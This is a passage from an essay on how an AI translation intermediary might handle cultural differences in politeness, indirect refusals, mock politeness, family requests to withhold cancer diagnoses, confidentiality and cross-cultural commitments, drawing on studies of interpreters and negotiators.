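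Offering the sender a choice respects their judgement, which matters because speakers in the SADAS test rejected about half of the rewrites they saw. To save time, the sender could choose once, using visible settings such as the "Japanese workplace" profile that Tenzer and colleagues suggest. But a national profile is an average, so a setting for "first email to a senior manager" would probably fit the reader better.

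Asking questions is most useful when the system cannot preserve both tone and meaning, as with many jokes. In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford et al., 2026), native speakers of 15 languages rated seven models' translations of marketing emails. Puns scored 1.45 out of 3 and idioms 1.65, compared with about 2.2 for references to holidays. Models often turned "Will you brie mine?" into "be my cheese", which loses both the joke and the romance. If the employee uses a pun to soften her request, the system should tell her that the pun doesn't work in Japanese and let her replace it.

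For routine messages, a system could combine these procedures:

1. Adapt the tone to the relationship described in the brief.
2. Have a separate model translate the result back.
3. Compare the facts, commitments and speech acts with those in the original.
4. Ask the sender about any difference, and otherwise deliver the message.
5. Let the recipient open the original.

Most senders would then see no questions, and the sender of the extension email would see one. The comparison in the third step can also fail, so a person should still check messages with serious consequences.

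### When an indirect message reaches a blunt reader

Suppose the department head replies that two more days "would be a little difficult". In Japanese business writing this often means no. An American who reads a literal translation may think the department head is still deciding, and wait. If the system writes "No" instead, the American will understand, but the system is guessing, and the department head might have agreed to one day.

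Clarifying a vague reply is harder than softening a clear request because the system has to work out what the writer has decided, so it should ask more often. It could privately ask the department head, "Should I tell her that an extension is not possible, or that a shorter one might be?" Offering both answers spares the department head from writing a flat refusal herself. If she can't be reached, the system can keep her wording and add a labelled note for both people that the phrase often means no.

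Apologies can be misread in translation. A Japanese supplier may write that he is deeply sorry for his company's shortcomings, meaning little more than "sorry for the trouble". An American buyer could read a literal translation as an acceptance of liability. But if the supplier is admitting a mistake, the buyer needs to know. The system should ask the supplier which he means unless the rest of the message makes it clear.

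Models may also be too soft for a blunt reader. Zhao and Hawkins had models choose feedback on a performance and compared their choices with people's choices in an earlier experiment. When the performance was poor and the only goal was to inform, people often chose "was bad", while the models sometimes chose milder wording. Those models are old, but the brief can guard against this by requiring any refusal or request to be in the first sentence. There is less evidence about translating in this direction, because Tenzer and colleagues and Merx and colleagues both translated only from English.

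### Deliberate rudeness and mock politeness

Sometimes a sender means to be rude. Suppose that after a third late payment, a supplier writes to a buyer, "Stop wasting my time and pay the invoice." If the system changes this to "We would appreciate payment at your earliest convenience," the buyer misses the warning that the supplier may stop delivering. The buyer needs to know that the supplier is angry, so the system should not remove the anger from the message.

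An AI intermediary should aim to make its translation as forceful as the original, which may require different words. An order that is curt in one language can be brutal when translated literally into another. If the system can't tell whether the sender meant to be rude, it should ask before delivering the message and respect the answer. An operator may forbid threats or insults, but the system should then tell the sender that it has not delivered the message, and should not send a milder version in the sender's name.

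Mock politeness, in which polite words carry an insult, is harder to recognise. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) asked six models to label 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock-polite. With plain instructions, the models got between 72% and 86% right, and the model the researchers examined most closely tended to mistake mock politeness for genuine politeness.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built from a Chinese television drama about rival consorts at an emperor's court. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within a few days. Everyone knows the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark hints that the child is not his. The empress notices the insult, but another listener takes the remark as sincere praise.

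OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the 34 models in the study. It correctly classified 89.6% of remarks as genuine, mock-polite or openly rude, but scored only 58.4% when describing how each listener would react. The second skill matters more for a translator, which must choose words that affect the listener as the original would. However, the study covers court intrigue, which is an extreme case, and an AI judge graded the descriptions of reactions.

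Explaining mock politeness in the brief may not help. Definitions improved some models' results in the smaller Chinese test, but lowered scores by 4.6 to 15.8 points for all three models that Kang and colleagues tried them on. An expert's comments on the particular remark raised one model's accuracy from 65.7% to 85.2%, though those comments contained much of the answer.

A system that recognises the insult still has to translate it. Suppose the buyer writes to the supplier, "How kind of you to reply after only three weeks." A sincere thank-you would lose the complaint. "You took far too long to reply" would state it openly, although she chose wording she could later defend as polite. The best translation keeps both the thanks and the "only three weeks", so the supplier can notice the contrast himself. If the irony would make no sense in his language, the system should ask her whether she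 wants to complain openly or just thank him.

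## Handling requests to withhold or soften information

An intermediary can change the tone of a message without deceiving anyone, as long as it keeps the facts. But a son who asks a hospital's translation system to leave out his mother's cancer diagnosis is asking it to remove a fact. Al-Shamsi, Al-Hajeili and Alrawi (2017), who treat cancer patients in the Gulf, call such requests "not uncommon" in *Chasing the Cure Around the Globe*. Doctors can also be tempted to withhold facts. *Ethical issues / Éthique et déontologie*, a Canadian article on medical consent, describes a family doctor who hesitates to tell a patient that an asthma drug might damage her hip, because she might stop taking it.

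### The arguments for silence and for telling her

The son could argue that the doctor should tell him and not his mother, because the news would harm her, relatives in their family bear such news for the patient, and the hospital should respect her values as well as its own.

People who fear that bad news will harm a patient usually mean that the patient will lose hope. In *Consultations between Immigrant Patients, Their Interpreters, and Their General Practitioners* (Wiking, Sundquist and Saleh-Stattin, 2013), an interpreter in Stockholm says that elderly patients may lose the desire to live, so doctors should tell the family, who can explain gradually. A relative in *Refugee Family Health Brokers’ (FHBs’) Experiences with Health Care Providers* recalls a mother who "almost died from just hearing the news". But a bad reaction may be due to how the doctor broke the news, and silence can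 also hurt. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) point out in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* that seriously ill patients probably can't be completely deceived, because they can feel themselves getting worse. A patient who has guessed the truth can't talk about her fears while everyone around her pretends that she will recover.

Some patients don't guess that they are dying. Kirby, Lwin and colleagues (2018), in *It doesn’t exist…*, interviewed a woman whose grandmother was in palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure. The family had avoided telling the grandmother she was dying, and she thought she might get better. This may have kept her calmer, but she had no reason to say goodbye.

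Only the son has made the claim about the family's customs, and his mother may not share his view of what relatives should do.

The son's appeal to his mother's values is more persuasive. Blackhall and colleagues warn that forcing information and decisions on a patient who doesn't want them may be another version of "doctor knows best". *Questioning Our Principles*, an anthropological paper, argues that individual autonomy is a Euro-American value that doctors cannot ethically apply everywhere. But if the hospital should follow the mother's values, it has to find out what they are, and her son has no authority to replace them with his own.

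The doctor could argue that the patient can only consent to treatment she understands, that only she knows how she would spend her remaining time, and that the staff will eventually have to lie if they stay silent. He concludes that he should tell her.

The Canadian article supports his point about consent, since it requires doctors to provide the relevant information and patients to understand it, but a patient can also choose to let someone else receive the information and decide. Her plans for her remaining time may depend so much on her family's that she wouldn't want to make them alone. Blackhall and colleagues cite an Italian cancer specialist's account of a medical culture in which people saw autonomy as isolating and burdensome for the very ill. Staying silent is not yet lying, but lying will be hard to avoid when she asks what the chemotherapy is for.

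The son and the doctor are both guessing what she wants. Surveys can show how often such guesses are likely to be wrong.

### What patients say they want

Blackhall and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers from the same background as the respondents described a patient with incurable cancer and asked what the doctor should do.

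| Share who agreed | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. The groups disagreed about whether the patient should hear the news too.

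The differences between ethnic groups are large, but they are a poor guide to any one person's answer. If a hospital guessed that every respondent would say "tell the patient" to the question about the diagnosis, it would be wrong about 28% of the time. Switching the guess to "don't tell" for Korean Americans, a small majority of whom gave that answer, would only reduce the errors to about 27%. Ethnicity helps more with the question about dying, where using it would reduce the errors from 46% to 38%.

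Opinions also varied within groups. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and spent more time with English speakers favoured telling the patient the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the rest. Among Korean Americans, 25% of people over 80 favoured it, compared with 52% of younger respondents.

These answers are three decades old, and they concern an imagined patient, so some respondents might have wanted something different for themselves. Norms about disclosure can also change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, 97% made it their policy to tell them.

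Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes published a study of Navajo views in the same year as the Los Angeles survey. Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995) reports that they interviewed 34 Navajo people, eight of whom worked in health care. In the traditional Navajo view, language shapes reality, so talking about a bad outcome can help cause it. The researchers asked 22 of the interviewees about advance directives, which are written instructions for a person's care if they can no longer decide for themselves. Only three found the idea somewhat acceptable, and ten refused to discuss it because they considered it too dangerous.

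CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, later wrote that 86% of those interviewed considered advance care planning a dangerous violation of Navajo values. That figure matches 19 of a group of 22 interviewees, not all 34. Carrese and Rhodes also described their interviewees as relatively traditional and noted that some Navajo people may expect frank discussion.

This Navajo objection is different from the son's. He wants the doctor to give the news to him rather than to his mother, but if the words themselves are dangerous, saying them to a relative may not make them safe.

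Evidence from Saudi Arabia bears more directly on his request. Al-Shamsi and colleagues cite two surveys, without percentages, as part of growing evidence that most Saudi patients want to know their diagnosis and outlook even when relatives ask doctors to withhold them. They believe the same is true in the United Arab Emirates because the two countries share a language, culture and religion, but a survey of Emirati patients would be stronger evidence. Still, the Saudi findings suggest that loving relatives often misjudge what a patient wants.

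Relatives may also want secrecy for reasons that have little to do with the patient's hopes. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a survey about children with cancer in which 63.3% of Japanese doctors and 6.6% of American doctors feared stigma and isolation if the community found out. The two groups differed much less on leaving disclosure to the family (16.3% and 6.9%). If the son is mainly worried about the neighbours, the hospital can promise not to tell them without hiding the diagnosis from his mother.

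### Asking how much to say, and through whom

Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to hear about their illness and take part in decisions, or prefer their family to handle both. The doctor should ask about the diagnosis and the prognosis separately, because a patient may want to know what disease she has but not how long she has left. In all four groups surveyed, support for telling a patient the diagnosis was at least 12 percentage points higher than support for telling a patient that she would probably die.

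Through the translation system, the doctor could say to the mother:

> Some people want to know everything about their health. Others want only the main points, or would like me to talk to someone they trust. What would you prefer? Would you like to make treatment decisions yourself, make them with your family, or leave them to someone else? You can change your mind at any time.

The son may object that this question gives the secret away, and it does if the hospital asks it only when the news is bad. Suppose ten of every hundred patients who have a certain scan turn out to have cancer. If the hospital asks only those ten, a patient who hears the question can infer that she has cancer. If it also asks a fifth of the other 90, she can infer that her risk is 10 in 28, or about 36%. If it asks all hundred, her risk is still 10%. A hospital should therefore ask everybody, preferably before the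 tests. It is too late to ask before the tests in this case, but the doctor can still use the same words he uses with patients whose results are good.

The doctor should first offer to ask the patient in private who should hear the news, because she may not want to contradict her son in front of him. If she wants her son to hear it, the doctor can tell him and record her choice. If she wants to hear it herself, the doctor can ask whether her son should be there.

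In the Australian study *Implementing advance care planning with people from ethnic minority backgrounds with cancer* (Chauhan, Sansom-Daly and colleagues, 2025), a nurse asks patients which words are acceptable to them and their families. To make clear to everyone whose answer counts, a cancer specialist in the study checks with the patient whether a relative may speak for them on particular matters.

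These questions might not suit the Navajo people who refused to discuss advance directives. Carrese later advised framing medical information positively, involving relatives and traditional healers, and preparing patients for news that may upset them, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Ethics in the Balance* (2015). *Navajo Nation workers help elders prepare for journey to Creator* describes health workers who begin with a poem that includes the line "when my last breath leaves me, I choose to die in peace". The poem lets them start a conversation about wills and resuscitation without predicting that the listener will die soon.

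### How interpreters have delivered bad news

Interpreters sometimes have to deliver news that someone else would deliver in their own culture. Hordyk, Macdonald and Brassard (2017), in *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec*, spoke to 24 current and former interpreters. In Nunavik, respected leaders and elders traditionally bring news of a death or a fatal illness, because they have the experience to guide a grieving family. Health centres expected interpreters to deliver this news, although many had no training and often knew the patients personally. Several felt they were breaking their community's norms.

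Some interpreters translated the doctor's words exactly. Others said that only God knew when a person would die, or conveyed the seriousness of an illness through gestures and vague statements. One interpreter told a patient, as the doctor had asked, that he might die soon, and people demanded to know why she had said it. Another recalled that many patients had thanked her for not telling them they had cancer.

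Their thanks suggest that some patients did prefer vagueness. But she also said that these patients had a rough idea of their outlook. Any who died without knowing could not tell her if they would have objected. She had also reassured the patients that they could lengthen their lives. If the doctor had not said so, she was giving her own medical opinion.

An AI system has even less standing to replace an elder. It can ask patients beforehand whom they want with them for important news, and pass their answer to the doctor. The doctor still has to give the medical facts, but an elder could introduce them and stay with the family afterwards.

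A smaller change of wording can help without hiding anything. Bhalla and colleagues retell the story of an interpreter for a patient who was about to learn that she had HIV. The interpreter feared that the doctor's exact words would leave the patient too shocked to take in the treatment options. In the original account, the doctor said, "Yup, you're positive," and the interpreter told the patient that "the tests are positive". A trainer later reprimanded the interpreter. He was right that she had changed the wording, but it was clear whose tests they were, so the patient still learned the result. A translation system could make the same change if both sides had agreed to that much adaptation. Otherwise, it should suggest the wording to the doctor first.

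In another case, a doctor showed a patient a scan of a huge kidney tumour and said, "There's nothing I can do about it." The interpreter could not bear to repeat this and softened it. Bhalla and colleagues note that the result was neither accurate nor complete. The interpreter would have done better to ask what the doctor meant by "nothing". If surgery was impossible but treatment could still relieve pain, the doctor could have said so. That would have been kinder and more informative, and the interpreter would not have had to make anything up.

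Literal translation can mislead too. A Mandarin-speaking nurse told Chauhan and colleagues that the literal translation of "palliative care" means "giving up". A Greek interpreter said that interpreters deliberately translate it as "respite care". This sounds gentler, but respite care usually means a temporary break for the people who look after a patient, so a family could expect the patient to come home. "Care to keep you comfortable and relieve your pain" would avoid both problems, as long as the doctor also explains whether the treatment is meant to cure the patient.

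In the Foundation for Narrative Inquiry in Bioethics' *Stories from Those Who Interpret for Others in Healthcare* (2025), the interpreter Elaine Hsieh describes a medical resident who called his patient's scoliosis the worst case he had ever seen. Hsieh knew how to say this in Chinese, but she was unsure how to be accurate without damaging the patient's trust in the resident. Translating the remark would have passed on an insult, while inventing a pleasant greeting would have attributed to the resident something he hadn't said. She avoided both by asking him how he wanted her to interpret his remark, so the patient heard a greeting that the resident had chosen.

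Her method works well for a tactless remark because the patient loses little when the speaker withdraws it. Letting the resident withdraw a diagnosis in the same way would be dangerous. Even the resident's remark contained a fact the patient might need to know, that his scoliosis was severe, and the resident still had to tell him that properly.

### A procedure for an AI intermediary

Bhalla and colleagues describe the literature on AI in interpreting as limited, so the following procedure relies mainly on the experience of human interpreters:

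1. Never invent anything, and never leave anything out silently.
2. Tell the speaker that a norm may be at stake, and let the speaker choose the words.
3. Offer to give the same facts in a different order or through a different person.
4. Ask the person concerned what she wants to hear, and from whom.
5. Hand over to a human if this does not settle the matter, or if someone could come to serious harm.

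When the son makes his request, the system should tell him that it can't leave out part of what the doctor says and that it will tell the doctor about his concern. It should also ask what he fears would happen if his mother knew. The doctor needs to hear about the request before the consultation. CHIA (2017) similarly expects interpreters to recognise that patient autonomy may conflict with a family's worldview, and to alert the doctor or someone else, such as a nurse, social worker or patient advocate.

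The system could tell the doctor, "Her son has asked me to leave out the diagnosis because he thinks she will lose hope. Would you like to ask her how much she wants to know before you discuss the results?" This reports what the son said about his mother without generalizing about what people from their country believe.

If the patient wants to know, the doctor can still present the information in a gentler order. He could ask what she already understands about her illness, warn her that the news is serious, and pause before naming the disease. He could then explain the treatment before discussing how long she might live, if she wants to discuss that. The system can suggest this order, but it should not rearrange his words while he is speaking, because when she reacted, he would not know which facts she had heard.

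The fourth step also follows the rule of trying reversible acts first, since the doctor can ask her again later but cannot undo telling her the diagnosis.

A human should take over if the mother and son disagree, if she seems afraid to answer, or if she becomes too distressed to follow the conversation. Many hospitals would be wise to use a human interpreter from the start for a cancer diagnosis. The system should give the human a short summary of what has happened, including the son's request, so nobody has to start over.

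The doctor might side with the son and say, "Tell her it's an infection." A translator that accurately repeats a speaker's lie has not itself lied, but the mother might then agree to chemotherapy without knowing what it is for. The system should decline to translate the statement, tell the doctor why, and alert a human such as the patient advocate. If it only stayed silent, the mother would not know that anything was wrong.

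She may also ask the system, "Do I have cancer?" while the doctor is out of the room. It should tell her what it tells every patient who asks about results, that the doctor will discuss them and that it can call him now. If it said "no" to healthy patients and "ask the doctor" to the others, people would soon work out what the second answer meant.

Sometimes the son will interpret for his mother. In *What is needed in culturally competent healthcare systems?* (White, Plompen and colleagues, 2019), hospital interpreters said that some relatives "interpret half the truth", and one described stepping in to correct them. A translation system that is listening could tell the doctor privately that the son left out the diagnosis. It should not tell the mother the diagnosis, because the doctor may not yet have asked whether she wants to hear it.

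### Remarks not meant for the other side

People say things in front of a patient that they would not say if she understood them. The trainer in the HIV case gave interpreters the rule of thumb of asking what would happen if the patient were comfortable speaking English. By that rule, the man with scoliosis should have heard the resident's remark. But a resident who knew that his patient understood English would probably have spoken more carefully, or apologised when he saw the man's face. The interpreter's question gave the resident a similar chance to correct himself.

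A microphone complicates this rule because it can pick up remarks made out of the patient's earshot, such as a conversation in the corridor. The system should translate only what people say to each other or in front of each other. It also needs a pause button that shows both sides when translation has stopped. If the buyer pauses translation during a call to confer with a colleague, the supplier should see this on his screen so that he doesn't mistake the silence for a fault.

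A speaker who forgot to pause the translation can ask the system to leave out a remark. The system can agree if the remark contains nothing the other person needs to know. For example, it can leave out a nurse's complaint about the canteen. But if the nurse said "I think we gave her the wrong dose", the system should tell the nurse that it can't simply drop the remark, and alert the doctor responsible for the patient.

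### Secrets told to the intermediary alone

A party may tell the intermediary something in confidence even after being warned not to. Bhalla and colleagues cite an author on mental health care who says interpreters feel like an "accomplice" when they know a patient is hiding the truth. They also report that some refugees worry about confidentiality when the interpreter comes from their own community, and may withhold information from the doctor as a result. A machine doesn't belong to that community, but it is safer only if the operator protects the recordings.

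Suppose the mother tells the system in the waiting room that she already knows she has cancer but has kept quiet to protect her son. Each of them is keeping the same secret from the other. Telling the son would end his objection, but it would also take away her choice about when to tell him. The system should encourage her to tell the doctor and offer to translate when she does.

Until she agrees, the system must not hint at what it knows. It should not suddenly advise the doctor to ask what she understands about her illness, because he might guess why. If the hospital includes that question in every consultation, she will have a chance to tell him without the system revealing anything. The usual exception for serious harm still applies. For example, if she said she was planning to end her life, the system should get human help at once and tell her it is doing so.

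The system should handle the son's request differently because it concerns someone else's words. If the system kept the request from the doctor, he would not know that somebody had tried to alter his message. The opening statement should therefore say that the system will report any such request to the person whose message it concerns. The system need not tell the mother about the request, since she could learn her diagnosis that way.

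The system may also have stored information from a patient's earlier visit. Bhalla and colleagues note that an interpreter can breach confidentiality just by telling a doctor that she has worked with the patient before. If the mother once used the system at a fertility or psychiatric clinic, it should not greet her as a returning user in front of her son.

### Telling the parties that the wording has changed

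How much an AI intermediary should disclose depends on what it changed and who chose the new wording. People would stop reading its notices if it reported every changed pronoun, but without any notices they could not tell whose words they were judging.

| Change | What the speaker should know | What the listener should know |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of address and sentence structure | A general notice before the conversation | The same general notice |
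| A phrase replaced because its literal translation would mislead | The new phrase and the reason for it | A labelled note with the original term |
| A tactless remark that the speaker rephrased | Nothing more, since the speaker chose the new words | A general notice that such checks happen |
| A statement that the system has not translated | What is missing and why | That something is missing, and whom to ask about it |

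Before changing a message itself, the system can check whether it could tell both people about the change without defeating its purpose. It could tell the department head that it adds honorifics, and the email would still be polite. It could tell the woman with HIV that the doctor had said "you're positive" instead of "the tests are positive", and she would have learned the same result. But it should refuse to leave out the mother's diagnosis, because the omission would only work if she did not know about it.

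The test does not apply to remarks that speakers rephrase, because people are free to reconsider what they say. For example, it would not have helped the patient with scoliosis to be told that the resident had first said something worse.

A gap in the translation is harder to handle. If the system stopped translating while the doctor and the son discussed the diagnosis in front of the mother, the notice required by the table would alarm her, but without one she would be the only person in the room who did not know what was going on. The doctor should instead talk to the son separately, and only after the mother has agreed. Then the system can translate everything said in front of her.

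The hospital should take the same care with the transcript. If it sends everyone the same record, the mother could open it at home and find the diagnosis she had asked the doctor to discuss only with her son. The hospital should keep that conversation in a separate part of her record and ask her before showing it. She should be able to read it whenever she wants, since she may change her mind about how much she wants to know.

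## Recording promises and debts that each side understands differently

A supplier and a buyer can read the same accurate transcript of their call and still disagree about what they promised. Norms about obligation differ on at least three points: when words create a commitment, whether people may reopen an agreement when circumstances change, and what a favour, gift or friendship obliges someone to do. An intermediary can translate every sentence correctly and still leave these points unsettled until one party feels cheated.

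### When words become a promise

People often show agreement without committing to anything. *Riding the Waves of Culture* (Trompenaars, 1997) describes a multinational oil company whose head office presented a new job-evaluation system to its Venezuelan managers, who applauded loudly. After lunch and some wine, a few of them explained that they actually chose whom to promote first, then sent those people to the personnel department to have job descriptions written to match. The visitors from head office could easily have taken the applause for a promise to use the system.

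Americans don't always treat their own words as binding either. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Under contract law, a buyer who orders 1,000 parts must take all of them or pay the seller's costs and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents he asked about this expected to cancel orders freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff said they often had to accept cancellations. One lawyer's clients objected when he called this a breach of contract, because they thought of the agreement as "an order". A foreign supplier who had heard that Americans take contracts literally might buy the steel for an order too early.

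### Whether an agreement may be reopened

Trompenaars explains many such disagreements with a contrast between universalism, which puts rules first, and particularism, which puts relationships and circumstances first. In his account, universalists see a contract as definitive, while particularists see it as a rough guideline. In one of his examples, an Arab manufacturer had a ten-year contract to buy ball bearings from a Canadian company. The orders stopped after about six years because the Canadian who had signed the contract had left. The manufacturer had never used the bearings and had bought them only out of loyalty to him.

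Another of Trompenaars's cases resembles the supplier's request for a higher price. A foreign buyer agrees to buy bauxite, an aluminium ore, in ten annual instalments at $4 a tonne below the world price. Six months later the world price has fallen by $7, so the contract price is now $3 above the market, and the buyer asks to renegotiate. The mining company could refuse because a deal is a deal, or change the terms to save the relationship. Trompenaars also offers an answer that combines the two, in which the company keeps the contract but considers a second one to offset some of the buyer's losses. He suspects that combined answers work better across cultures, but he was still testing this when he wrote.

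Macaulay's businessmen often behaved like particularists. Even firms with a detailed contract would settle a late delivery as if the contract did not exist. One purchasing agent explained that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. None of the 12 purchasing agents or 10 sales managers had been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

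These interviews are more than 60 years old, and Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased. He also found exceptions, such as makers of special industrial machines, who negotiated their contracts carefully because each machine tied up so much of their capital. One sales manager had seen a competitor sued for over half a million dollars. Legal rights could affect a negotiation even when nobody mentioned them. Still, the interviews are a good reason not to assume that an American buyer will refuse to reopen a price, since her industry and the money at stake may matter more than her nationality.

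### What friends and favours can ask for

In *Perceptions of Social Responsibilities in India and in the United States*, Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990) asked Indians and Americans about people who had failed to help their child, a best friend or a stranger with a minor, moderately serious or life-threatening need. Indians tended to see a moral failing in every case, while Americans tended to see one only when a life was at stake or when a parent ignored a child's moderately serious need. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a later overview of this research, reports that Americans tend to treat helping as a personal choice and Indians as a duty that comes with a role. It adds that Indians were highly satisfied both when they acted on their own choice and when they met an expectation, so a duty need not feel like a burden.

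The train-ticket dilemma, which sharply divided Indian and American respondents, comes from the same research. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* describes a man who was carrying the ring to his friend's wedding, had tried everything else, and could steal a ticket only from a rich man. These details make the theft easier to excuse, so the answers may not predict what people would do for a friend at work.

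Trompenaars used a different dilemma, which the American researchers Stouffer and Toby had devised. You are riding with a close friend who hits a pedestrian while driving at 35 miles an hour or more in a 20-mile-an-hour zone. There are no witnesses, and his lawyer says you may save him from serious consequences by swearing that he was driving at 20. Respondents said whether the friend had a definite right, some right or no right to expect this, and whether they would swear to it. Two similar dilemmas involve a journalist reviewing a friend's bad restaurant and an insurance company's doctor who has minor doubts about a friend's health.

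| Share who put the rule before the friend | Car accident | Restaurant review | Insurance examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93% | 66% | 57% |
| France | 73% | 63% | 54% |
| Japan | 68% | 55% | 64% |
| India | 54% | 48% | 53% |
| China | 47% | 50% | 57% |

A country's score on one dilemma is a poor guide to its score on another. The United States and China are 46 points apart on the car accident dilemma, but they score the same on the insurance examination, where Japan scores higher than both. Trompenaars suggests that the Japanese respondents were weighing loyalty to a company against loyalty to one friend outside it.

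The scoring is also flawed, because it mixes what people would do with what they think a friend may expect. The published score counts everyone who said the friend had no right to expect help, whatever they would have done, plus those who said he had some right but would not have lied for him. Trompenaars nevertheless concludes that two thirds of Venezuelans would lie to protect the driver. Hofstede (1996), in *Riding the Waves of Commerce*, reanalysed the country figures from an earlier edition and could clearly confirm only two of the seven dimensions in Trompenaars's model. Universalism survived, but only merged with another dimension. Hofstede also doubted that the questions properly covered what they were meant to measure. He had a rival model to defend, but the uneven results in the table partly support his doubts.

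Experiments on returning favours don't show a simple contrast between East and West either. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, 270 Americans and 260 Japanese decided how many points to give back to a fictitious partner who had trusted them. About 30% of the Japanese and 13% of the Americans returned at least 60% of the points. But in random pairs of one participant from each country, the Japanese participant would have returned more in 46% of pairs, the American in 28%, and both would have fallen into the same bracket of points returned in the rest. In *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, Americans, unlike Singaporeans, increased their giving over time. *Short-term direct reciprocity of prosocial behaviors in Japanese preschool children* cites research in which Japanese students tended to feel more indebted after receiving help than American or Thai students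 did.

One proposed explanation is that relationships are harder to replace in Japan, so offending someone has worse consequences. The trust experiment complicates this, because people who thought others could easily leave a relationship returned more, not less.

Favours also mattered in Wisconsin, where Macaulay describes salesmen taking purchasing agents to dinner and giving them Christmas presents. A seller's engineers might help a buyer's engineers, who could return the favour by writing specifications that only that seller could meet. Debts like these never appear in a contract, and the buyer's employer might not want to honour them. If the supplier offers the buyer free engineering help, the intermediary can ask both of them whether the supplier expects anything in return.

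### "It is possible"

Suppose an American manager in Singapore asks a Japanese colleague in Tokyo, "Will the report be ready by 5 p.m.?" because he wants to show it to a client at 5:30. She is waiting for sales figures from another office and replies 可能です, literally "It is possible". Tenzer and colleagues use this reply to illustrate hesitation, but it can also be a plain yes, and they did not measure how often it signals hesitation. The shared AI translator has no information about the missing figures, so it can't determine which meaning she intends when it chooses among four translations.

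| The manager reads | What he relies on | If she meant yes | If she had doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | He tells the client to expect the report | The plan works | The client waits, and she seems to have broken a promise |
| "No." | He cancels the meeting | He cancelled for nothing, and she seems unhelpful | He is prepared, but never learns that part of the report might be ready |
| "It is possible." | His own guess, which is probably yes | The plan works | The client waits, though the record shows what she said |
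| "It is possible," with a note that the system is checking whether this is firm | Nothing yet | He loses a few minutes | He finds out in time to change the plan |

The literal phrase is accurate, but it makes it easy for him to hear what he hopes to hear. "No" may be close to her meaning, but it attributes to her a refusal she avoided making. The version with a note is best here. If disappointing the client would do ten times as much harm as asking a needless question, the question is worth asking whenever there is more than a 10% chance that she has doubts.

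Wording the question as "Please confirm that you will finish by 5 p.m." could offend her, because she has already answered and he would seem to doubt her word. She would also have to either refuse a manager openly or promise something that depends on another office. If she says yes to escape the question, he is worse off than before, because he now has a meaningless confirmation.

A better question blames the translation, asks about the plan and makes every answer acceptable. The system cannot offer her more time on the manager's behalf, so it first asks him what would still be useful if the full report were late. He says the main tables would be enough for the client. The system then writes to her:

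> I am not sure I translated your reply clearly. Which should he plan for: the full report at 5 p.m. Singapore time (6 p.m. in Tokyo), or the main tables then and the rest tomorrow morning? He says either would be fine. Are you waiting for anything from someone else?

She chooses the tables and mentions the sales figures. The system sends each of them the same short record in their own language: main tables by 6 p.m. Tokyo time and the full report by 10 a.m. tomorrow, both on condition that the figures arrive by 4 p.m. If they don't, she will tell him then. At 4 p.m. the figures are still missing, so she writes to him and he moves the client to the next day, without either of them breaking a promise.

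### Closing an agreement

A larger agreement has more points that need the same care. Macaulay distinguishes four ways two parties can deal with an issue. They can agree on it explicitly, share an understanding they never mention, hold different assumptions without knowing it, or not think of it at all. In his example of different assumptions, the seller of ten taxis assumes he only has to repair a faulty one, while the buyer assumes the seller will also pay for lost fares. Different assumptions are the most dangerous for an intermediary, because both parties feel they have agreed.

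Before the parties finish, the intermediary can take them through four steps:

1. Restate each commitment in both languages, including who will do what, by when and on what condition.
2. List what is firm and what either party may reopen, with the event that allows it and what happens in the meantime.
3. Ask each party what they expect of the other that nobody has mentioned.
4. Record any remaining disagreement in words that both accept as a fair description of it.

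The third step is difficult because people rarely notice what they take for granted. People asked "Do you have any other expectations?" will usually say no. Concrete questions work better, such as "What should happen if your costs rise by a fifth?", "What if you need only half the order?" or "What if the person who signed this leaves?" Each party should answer before seeing the other's reply, so that the more powerful one doesn't set the answer for both.

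Suppose the supplier and the buyer are agreeing terms for a second year. Their record might look like this:

| Subject | What the record contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1,000 parts a month, delivered by the fifth | Firm |
| Price | $10 each. Either party may ask for talks if material costs change by more than 10%, and deliveries continue at $10 during the talks | May be reopened |
| Cancelling an order | The buyer may cancel up to 14 days before delivery and pays for any material already cut | Firm |
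| Help in a bad year | The supplier expects the buyer to share his losses. The buyer is willing to talk but accepts no duty to pay | Not agreed |

A model asked for a smooth summary might replace the last row with "The parties will support each other in good faith." Both parties could sign that sentence, each believing it supports their own view. The version in the table is less pleasant to read, but it lets the supplier decide whether to save some money or ask for a higher price now.

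The two language versions can also come to differ. Macaulay describes a similar problem with printed forms, which American law teachers call the battle of the forms. A buyer sends an order with her terms on the back, the seller accepts on a form with different terms on the back, and both file the papers without reading them. One packaging manufacturer checked its orders from sample days in four years and found that between 59.5% and 75% had produced no agreement on terms or no contract at all. A bilingual record should therefore state which version counts if they differ, and whether the parties intend the record to be legally binding.

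Macaulay found that negotiating over unlikely events could delay or lose a sale. Some businessmen also took a very detailed contract as a sign of distrust, and feared that the other side would then do only what the contract required. So the intermediary should limit its questions to events that are fairly likely or very expensive. The parties may also prefer to leave something vague, which is fine as long as both know they have.

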